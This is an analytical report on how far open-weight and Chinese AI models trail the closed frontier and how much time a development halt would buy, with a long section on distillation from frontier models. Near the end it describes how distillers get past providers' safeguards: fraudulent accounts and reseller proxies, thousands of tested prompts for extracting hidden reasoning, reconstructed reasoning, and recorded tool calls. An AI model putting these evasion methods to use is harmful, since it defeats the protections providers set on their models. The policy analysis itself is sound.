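| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

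It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think it is. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length before answering. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving with every era, but that overstates the decline, since the six months for GPT-5.2 is about 70% of the 8.5 months for o1-preview. AISI's figures also point to a shorter lag than in 2025. The chart based on the Intelligence Index shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, and recent lags of 2 to 3.5 months. But Epoch AI's averages barely changed.

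### Which way the errors run

Whether open models have caught up can depend on the test. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the updated DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 closed the gap that o1-preview had opened. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracks the same models on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that its makers keep private. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, neither the updated R1 nor any other open model had caught up with o1 on these tasks. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on them.

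Whether a benchmark's questions are private probably explains much of this. Public questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and developers can also train a model on similar tasks until its score rises. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and suggests that developers of open models tune harder to the public ones. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, almost twice as far.

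Private benchmarks also have faults. OpenAI has had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and any advantage from this would exaggerate closed models' lead. But most indices rely on public tests, so the choice of benchmarks is more likely to have made Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag too short than too long.

The gap may be larger in ordinary work than on any benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better products Anthropic has built around its model, and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real tasks.

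Hosting, by contrast, can make the lag look longer than it is. A closed model runs on its maker's own service or a close partner's, but testers often rent an open model from an outside company, especially if they don't want to send private questions to the developer. A faulty installation can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's score table includes copies of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 hosted by two outside companies, Fireworks and Together, and AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open models it tested. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the models, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones as a result.

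The gap may also depend on an attacker's budget. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), not the same amount of money. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend could therefore use more tokens with the open models, and larger allowances can help a great deal. In the work that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its allowance from two million tokens to ten million. For such an attacker, the open models might be closer to the frontier than AISI's comparison suggests. But more tokens may not have helped GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", where it kept up with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps and then stalled.

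### Models that exist before their release

All these measurements date a closed model from its release, or at least from the day outsiders could use it. A halt freezes the frontier at the best model that exists, which may still be available only inside the company. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable. The GPT-4 delay is longer than most of the lags in the table.

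Open developers also hold models back for a while. When AISI published its results in July, Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3 but planned to release the weights only at the end of the month. To compare finished models instead of released ones, one has to correct for both delays:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days before release and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, the two models would have been finished 148 days apart. Nobody outside the two companies knows the real delays, so this example only illustrates how much they could matter. The lag between releases understates the lag between finished models whenever the closed company waits longer than the open one. That seems likely for the most dangerous models, which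 need the most testing.

Cloutier and colleagues also bring up the delays to answer the argument that open models appear to catch up faster now only because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety tests. The GPT-4 delay suggests that long waits are nothing new, so the objection doesn't undermine the trend over time, though it could still apply to the size of the lag in any one year.

Some closed models are missing from the comparison. Epoch AI can give a model an ECI score only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, and it notes that the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. For instance, its table lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician without a score. Raschka gives a similar warning about his figures. A halt could therefore freeze capabilities well above the level of any model in the public rankings.

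### Open against closed, or China against the United States

Amodei's estimate of the American lead is over Chinese developers in general, whether or not they publish their weights. Epoch AI also measured this lag and found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For each day since 2023 on which both countries had a score, Epoch AI calculated the lag by finding the last time the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model of that day, counting a difference of up to one ECI point as a tie.

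Chinese models' lag behind American ones overlaps with the open-weight lag because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, while the leading American models are closed. The same model often determines both lags. Kimi K2.6, for example, was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

China's lag and the open-weight lag diverged in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. This open-weight model matched the frontier, but it was American, so China's lag did not change. This helps to explain why Epoch AI's average lag is seven months for China but only 3.5 months for open models over nearly the same years, though different rules for ties and averages also play a part. Some strong Chinese models are also closed. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as online services, so they count when measuring China's lag but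 not the open-weight lag.

The seven-month lag is an average that includes long early lags, and the data seem to end in December 2025. At that point no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was more than four points above o3.

If a halt bound only American companies, the relevant lag would be China's, since closed Chinese models would count too. The halt would also leave the strongest open-weight developer free to continue, as the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's index. Neither measurement would include a model that a Chinese developer trained in secret.

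## How does a lag translate into time bought by a halt?

Converting a lag into time bought requires an assumption about how fast the followers move during the halt. A small model makes that assumption explicit, using three quantities:

- G, the gap in index points between the frozen level and the best open-weight model when the halt begins
- f, the frontier's pace before the halt, in points a year
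- p, the followers' pace after the halt begins, in points a year

The lag, G/f, is the time the frontier took to cover the gap. The catch-up time, G/p, is the time the followers will need to cover it. The two are equal only if p equals f.

Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in the first five months of 2026 and found that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024 (or 14, counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024). At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. Nobody can measure p until a halt happens, so its value here is an assumption. If p is also 15, the followers catch up in 6.4 months. If they slow to 7.5 points a year, they need 12.8 months. These numbers, and the others derived from the model below, illustrate the arithmetic and aren't forecasts.

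The ECI's arbitrary unit doesn't affect the results. If Epoch AI doubled the size of a point, G, f and p would all halve and the times would stay the same. The model does assume that each pace is steady, so a point near the top of the scale takes as long to gain as one lower down.

Uncertainty about the gap matters less than uncertainty about p. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which would take 5.6 to 8.8 months to close at 15 points a year. Halving p would double those times, adding at least 5.6 months, which is more than the 3.2 months between the two ends of the interval. The gap may lie outside the interval, however, if private benchmarks are the better guide. *How far behind are open models?*, the 17-benchmark comparison, puts open models eight to ten months behind on private tests, or 10 to 12.5 points at 15 points a year.

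### When the argument is right

Suppose the leaders stop permanently. Without the halt, they would have reached a level x points above the frozen one after x/f years. Now the followers have to get there instead, and they start G points below the frozen level, so they need (G + x)/p years. The halt therefore delays that level by

delay = (G + x)/p − x/f

If p equals f, the x terms cancel and the delay is G/f, which is the lag. Every capability above the frozen level then arrives exactly one lag late, or 6.4 months, and different companies build the best models. The argument holds in this case, and a permanent halt would gain no more time than a halt of 6.4 months.

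Before any halt, p has been close to f. In Epoch AI's scores, the best open-weight model rose from 139.7 in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) to 157.3 in July 2026 (Kimi K3), or about 12 points a year. Measured from Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the rate is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 for the frontier. But these rates come from a period when the frontier was moving, and the argument holds only if the followers keep up their pace after it stops.

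### Why the model gives six months and Epoch AI gives four

Epoch AI's estimate of four months depends on its generous rule for ties. At 15 points a year, the frontier gains only 5 points in four months, so the rule in effect leaves out about 3 of the 8 points. The strict rule gives six months, which is close to the model's 6.4. The October 2025 estimate has a similar mismatch. Epoch AI's headline average was three months, but at 15 points a year the frontier would take 5.6 months to gain the 7 points in its reported gap.

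The rest of the difference comes from jumps in the frontier, which can greatly affect a lag measured on a single day. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the best Chinese model when it came out on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's May scores put it at 149.9, just below GPT-5's 150, so it was eight months behind. A later fit raised its score by one point to 150.9, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then became the first closed model to match it, and the lag fell by more than three months, to less than five.

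After a halt, four months is closer to the shortest time in which an open-weight model might reach the frozen level. If p equals f, 6.4 months is a better estimate of how long it would probably take.

### Slower followers, shorter halts and a faster frontier

If followers improve more slowly than the leaders would have, the delay is longer for capabilities further above the frozen level. For example, the leaders would have taken one year to reach a level 15 points higher, roughly the distance from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Fable 5. Followers have 23 points to cover, which takes just over three years at 7.5 points a year. They reach that level about 25 months later than the leaders would have, although they need only 12.8 months to reach the frozen level. Each further point adds 0.8 months to the delay.

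So when p is below f, the time bought has no single value. In this example, a halt gains about 13 months if it is meant to hold back a model slightly better than today's, and about 37 months if it is meant to hold back one 30 points better. The gain is smallest for custody, because the followers at their old pace would have published a model at the frozen level after 6.4 months anyway. Companies therefore keep exclusive control of that capability for only 6.4 months longer than without the halt.

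The catch-up time would last a year only if p fell to 8 points a year, which is about how fast the frontier moved before April 2024. Lasting two years would require 4 points a year, barely a quarter of the recent pace.

Followers might also slow down once they pass the frozen level. Until then they know that each step is possible and may have a model to copy, but afterwards they have to work out the steps themselves. If they advance at 15 points a year up to the frozen level and at 7.5 beyond it, they catch up in 6.4 months, exactly as in the original argument, and custody gains no extra time. But they need another two years to reach a level 15 points higher, and they get there more than 18 months after the frontier would have without a halt. New methods can change the pace by this much. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI finds that models without that method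 advanced by only 6.

In the opposite case, followers are already gaining on the frontier. If they move at 20 points a year, they reach the frozen level in 4.8 months, and the halt delays a level 15 points higher by less than two months. Without a halt, they would have overtaken the leaders after about 19 months, so the halt doesn't delay any level that would be reached after that.

A halt may also end before the followers catch up. If all the leaders stop for three months and then resume at their old pace, they still have the best models, and each later frontier model arrives three months late. The lag limits the time a halt buys only if the halt lasts longer than the followers need to catch up.

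Slower followers raise that limit. Suppose the leaders stop for 18 months while the followers advance at 7.5 points a year. When the leaders resume, the followers are about 3 points above the frozen level. The leaders overtake them about five months later, and every capability beyond that point arrives the full 18 months late. The leaders might advance faster after the halt than before it, because better chips and new research would have accumulated during the halt, and that would shorten the delay.

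All this assumes that the frontier would otherwise have kept advancing at 15 points a year. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" fear that it would speed up as AI takes over AI research. Its pace has nearly doubled before, from about 8 points a year to 15 in 2024. Without a halt, if the pace doubled again to 30, the leaders would gain 15 points in six months. Followers still moving at 15 points a year would need 18.4 months to reach that level, so a halt would delay it by about a year instead of 6.4 months.

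But followers can use AI for research too. Models at the frozen level stay in use during a halt, and the followers' own models keep improving. If the followers also sped up to 30 points a year, every delay would shrink to 3.2 months. Acceleration makes a halt more valuable if speeding up research requires models above the frozen level, which the halt prevents the leaders from building, and less valuable if existing models are enough.

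The table lists these illustrative cases. Each starts with a gap of 8 points. Unless otherwise noted, the halt is permanent and the frontier would have gained 15 points a year without it.

| Case | Months until followers reach the frozen level | Months by which the halt delays a level 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Followers move at 15 points a year | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Followers move at 7.5 | 12.8 | 24.8 |
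| Followers move at 15 up to the frozen level, 7.5 beyond it | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| Followers move at 20 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Followers move at 15, halt ends after three months | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Followers move at 15, frontier would have sped up to 30 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Followers speed up to 30, frontier would have too | 3.2 | 3.2 |

### A forecast of the catch-up time

Most published figures are lags, because a catch-up time requires a forecast. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 made such a forecast in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The piece compares Chinese models with American ones, and calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap.

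scaling01 estimated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the available benchmark results. That put it between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were 5.3 and 4.4 months old. Smooth lines fitted to US and Chinese models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Extending the Chinese trends to 161 gave three estimates.

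| Trend | Date it reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11 (8.7–14.4) |

The months count from the launch of Mythos Preview, so they estimate the catch-up time for a halt that began that day. They are about twice as long as the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. It would be easy to conclude that Chinese developers are much slower, but scaling01's own trend lines don't show that. Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI. (Anthropic gained 18.1, or 25 if Mythos Preview counts.)

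Most of the difference comes from the size of the gap on the starting day. On 7 April, GLM-5.1 was about 11 points below Mythos Preview. Closing that gap would take 8.8 months at 15 points a year, or 9.6 months at Moonshot's pace. By July, Kimi K3 had closed about half of it, but the backward-looking measure did not count Mythos Preview because Kimi K3 was still well below it. Only the 11-month figure for Chinese models as a group implies a slower pace, about 12 points a year.

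The starting day would matter in a real halt too. If an alarming new model persuades governments or companies to stop, the halt will begin just after a jump in the frontier, when the gap is larger than usual. The average lag would then underestimate the time bought, even if the followers advanced as fast as the frontier had before the halt.

The intervals in the table don't include the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score of 161. If its true score were 166, Moonshot would need about four more months to catch up. From 24 February, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of the model. A halt on that date would have frozen the frontier at roughly the same level six weeks earlier, so catching up would have taken six weeks longer, though scaling01 isn't certain that it was the same version.

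Kimi K3 gave little reason to expect a faster trend. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3*, on thezvi, that its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Epoch AI later scored the model at 157.3, almost two points above scaling01's estimate. But Claude Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5, so the gap between the two models barely changed.

The choice of index could change the forecast much more. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The Chinese trend was projected to overtake the American one in late 2027 on that index, but never on the ECI. So the two indexes give different answers about whether p has been above or below f, even before a halt. For this question scaling01 prefers the ECI, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

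### Checking the forecast against Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It went on sale as an online service on 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and its weights followed on 4 November. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published an ECI score for it, so nobody can yet check the forecast on the scale that scaling01 used. If Moonshot's scores had kept rising by 13.8 points a year from Kimi K3's official score, the new model would score about 161.5, a point below Fable 5.

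Raschka finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5 and level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. According to scaling01, Fable 5 scores about a point below Mythos Preview on the ECI and is probably a smaller model distilled from it. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are similarly close on the Progress Index, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos Preview by 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. That is about seven weeks earlier than the central forecast for Moonshot and three days before the start of the forecast's 90% interval.

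Even so, the catch-up time on the Progress Index is longer than the lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days after Fable 5, the model it passed. A new open model often passes an older closed model and scores close to a more recent one, and its lag at release is measured only from the more recent one. After a halt there would be no more recent model, so the catch-up time would run from the frozen model's release to the release of the open model that caught up with it.

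Other tests make it doubtful that Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Moonshot's own results. The company built the model by giving Kimi K3 a large additional round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of fields. The model beats Fable 5.1 on many tests of coding and office work, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (65.7% to 57.9%). But it scores 31.5 to Fable 5.1's 53.5 on Program Bench, another coding test, and 39.4 to 55.1 on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions.

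The difference is also large on a test that Moonshot didn't choose. On a set of 60 programming tasks on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which require an agent to navigate unfamiliar systems and spot hidden risks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 16.7% and Fable 5.1 scores 32.2%. This result isn't conclusive either, because Surge AI designed the test itself and sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scores slightly lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

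Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 20.7 on ExploitGym, against 30.4 for Fable 5.1, partly because Moonshot deliberately limited its cyber abilities. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, which the company says lowered the model's score on a difficult internal test from 90.5% to 81%. A company can therefore slow its progress in one dangerous field while maintaining its pace elsewhere, and using a single p for all capabilities obscures this difference.

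For a halt beginning on 7 April 2026, the estimates run from just under seven months on the Progress Index to 11 months on the slowest of scaling01's trends. Both estimates are based on followers' progress while the leaders were still releasing better models. Between April and November, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Moonshot could learn from all of them while it built Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the leaders' releases helped the followers, p would be lower in a halt than scaling01's trends suggest, and catching up would take longer.

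## How much of the followers' progress is learned from frontier models?

Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of training their models on the answers of Claude, the model family that includes Opus, Fable and Mythos. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. By one estimate, it accounts for about six and a half months of China's progress. Some people who train open models or have visited the Chinese developers think it matters much less.

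### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing faulty programs. It collects a few hundred thousand of them and sends each one to a stronger model, the teacher, with instructions to reason step by step and then write the fix. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

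Next, the developer runs every repaired program and discards those that fail. It also discards refusals and near-duplicates. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining solutions token by token, much as the student learned to predict ordinary text during pretraining.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own successes on new tasks. The teacher's solutions help here too, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. As a made-up example, a student that solves one task in 10,000 needs about 10,000 attempts for each success, but only about 20 if the teacher's solutions raise its success rate to one in 20.

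But Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student has to make those attempts itself, and that making them takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore shorten this stage, but a follower still needs its own hardware and training tasks.

The teacher can also judge work that has no automatic test, such as a legal memo. The developer can give the teacher a list of criteria for marking the student's attempts and use the marks as the reward. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way.

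Copying is attractive because finding a capability by trial and error takes so much computing power. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. As an example of what copying can do, the article says DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

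DeepSeek was free to do that with its own model, and most developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. Lambert notes that closed models' terms of service have long forbidden customers to train competing models on the outputs, and that these customers get less than the full benefit of distillation. In the original 2015 technique, the student model is trained to match the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token, while a customer of a closed model sees only the token that the teacher outputs.

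### What the American companies allege

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude and collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers). It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while this was going on, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

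Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba's system allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says that Alibaba then used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models, and that it also had Claude help build its training environments and model-development software.

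Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending some customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's, and keeping the exchanges for training. It also counted more than 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). That is 80 times the February disclosure's number, which Lambert had considered too small to matter. The September report covers seven China-based companies, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

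These accusations come from a competitor, and evidence of large-scale copying supports the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that Anthropic has urged on US policymakers. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in Moonshot's case, data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders can't check any of this.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had reported campaigns by Chinese companies similar to those Anthropic alleges. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though they could have learned this from transcripts on the public internet.

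None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the disclosure. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their rapid progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Their denial could be true even if they had distilled on a large scale.

If the counts are roughly right, the followers have had plenty of training data. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in the February disclosure alone. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But the amount of data doesn't determine how much a student model learns from it. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

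### What distillation is worth in months

The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has used this mismatch to estimate how much distillation helps, and ChinaTalk gives the derivation.

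IFP starts with the 16-fold advantage in computing power, which takes into account what Chinese developers rent abroad. It calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

The result can be translated back into computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. If distillation is as good as multiplying a follower's computing power by c, it recovers

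13 × log(c) / log(16) months

Distillation therefore recovers 6.5 months only if c is 4. It would recover 3.3 months if c were 2 and 10.8 months if c were 10.

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) bears directly on c. It examines DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the distilled models reached scores that would otherwise have required at least a hundred times more pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, matching their scores without distillation would have required only several times more. Smaller models lost more in the distillation.

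| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token.)

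Because the saving varies so much from test to test, Ho also looks for cases that cover a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had made other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distilled from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer weights, since they run so fast. Yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require remembering many facts.

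Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's implied factor of four fits that range, but both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Those experiments also overstate the savings from distilling closed models. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI try to hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek was also training small models to catch up with a large one, and a company training a model near the frontier has less to gain from each example.

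IFP's arithmetic has another weak point. It subtracts the observed lead of six or seven months from the predicted 13 and attributes the whole difference to distillation, but followers also copy published methods and buy datasets that the leaders have already paid to develop. ChinaTalk adds these to distillation and so puts the total benefit somewhat above 6.5 months. The observed lead may also be an underestimate. Open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks, and if that is closer to the truth for Chinese models, distillation and all the other factors together account for only three to five months.

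Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar but vaguer estimate: without distillation, the gap could almost double. The Hindustan Times article puts the gap at three to six months, so distillation could be shortening it by almost that much.

### Who depends on it

Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the benefit of copying in months. He agrees that it can bring large gains quickly in a field where a developer has no training pipeline of its own. But he doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training (the training after pretraining), because they are good at reinforcement learning and have to do it on their own models anyway. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. That version learned to reason, though less efficiently and less tidily than the version DeepSeek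 first trained on examples.

Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, argues, by contrast, that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. He cites Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distill models, and argues that step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable capability to distill because it is the most expensive to build. The papers are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they don't show what Chinese developers could have achieved without it.

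Kevin Xu visited most of China's leading AI developers this year, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. He attributes distillation to a shortage of data in a post on Interconnected. American developers buy worked examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay software engineers and consultants to produce them. China has no comparable industry, and one team told him that the Chinese suppliers it had tried were too unreliable to be worth the money.

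According to Xu, independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore needed Claude's outputs most. AI teams inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance, could draw on data from the rest of the business. He expects a complete cut-off to set the independents back temporarily and to affect the others less. He argues that a data industry needs little capital and would grow in China once there was demand for it.

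Xu wrote this about three months before Anthropic's September report, which named Alibaba as the largest distiller Anthropic had measured and Xiaomi as another. Both are among the large companies that Xu thought could manage without distillation. Alibaba may have distilled because it was cheap and not because it had no alternative, so the report doesn't refute his prediction of a temporary setback, but it does make it harder to believe that losing distillation would barely affect the large companies.

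ByteDance fits his account better. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported motive was to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another, that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it hard ever to get ahead. If ByteDance obeys the ban and its models keep pace with Alibaba's and Moonshot's, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. The evidence would be stronger if ByteDance had less computing power than they do, but it is one of China's richest technology companies.

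Sources also disagree about how closely a student can approach its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't reproduce the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Both claims can be true if students match or pass their teachers in some fields and fall short in others.

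### Whether the leaders can cut followers off

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of the reasoning that their models write while working on a problem. They use small models called classifiers to flag requests that look like attempts at extraction, and they check any reasoning that customers send back in later requests. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

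Anthropic now charges for some requests that Claude refuses, so that failed extraction attempts are expensive. It may lose about 5 to 7% of its revenue because of the new measures.

A 99% reduction in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months would still leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1. A 90% reduction would leave 15 million. The remaining exchanges are less useful without the model's reasoning, but followers have ways to replace it. ChinaTalk reports that researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically.

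Programming skill is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude repairs a program on a customer's computer, it sends instructions, known as tool calls, to open a file, change a line or run the tests. These have to reach the customer's computer to have any effect, so Anthropic can't hide them. A follower can record these sequences, keep those that end with the program passing its tests, and train on them without seeing Claude's reasoning.

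According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have copied most in programming by agents and are closest to the frontier there. Anthropic's counts fit the claim about copying. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were mainly about programming by agents, and Alibaba's campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. This field matters a great deal for a halt because AI research and writing software attacks are both largely programming.

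Banning accounts doesn't work for long either. In China, resellers known as transfer stations offer Claude through foreign proxies, and some save their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data, so the buyers never have to contact Anthropic. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. Anthropic also describes one developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

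Lambert believes nobody can stop distillation completely while a model is on sale to software developers. A company could restrict its best models to its own products, but would lose much of its market.

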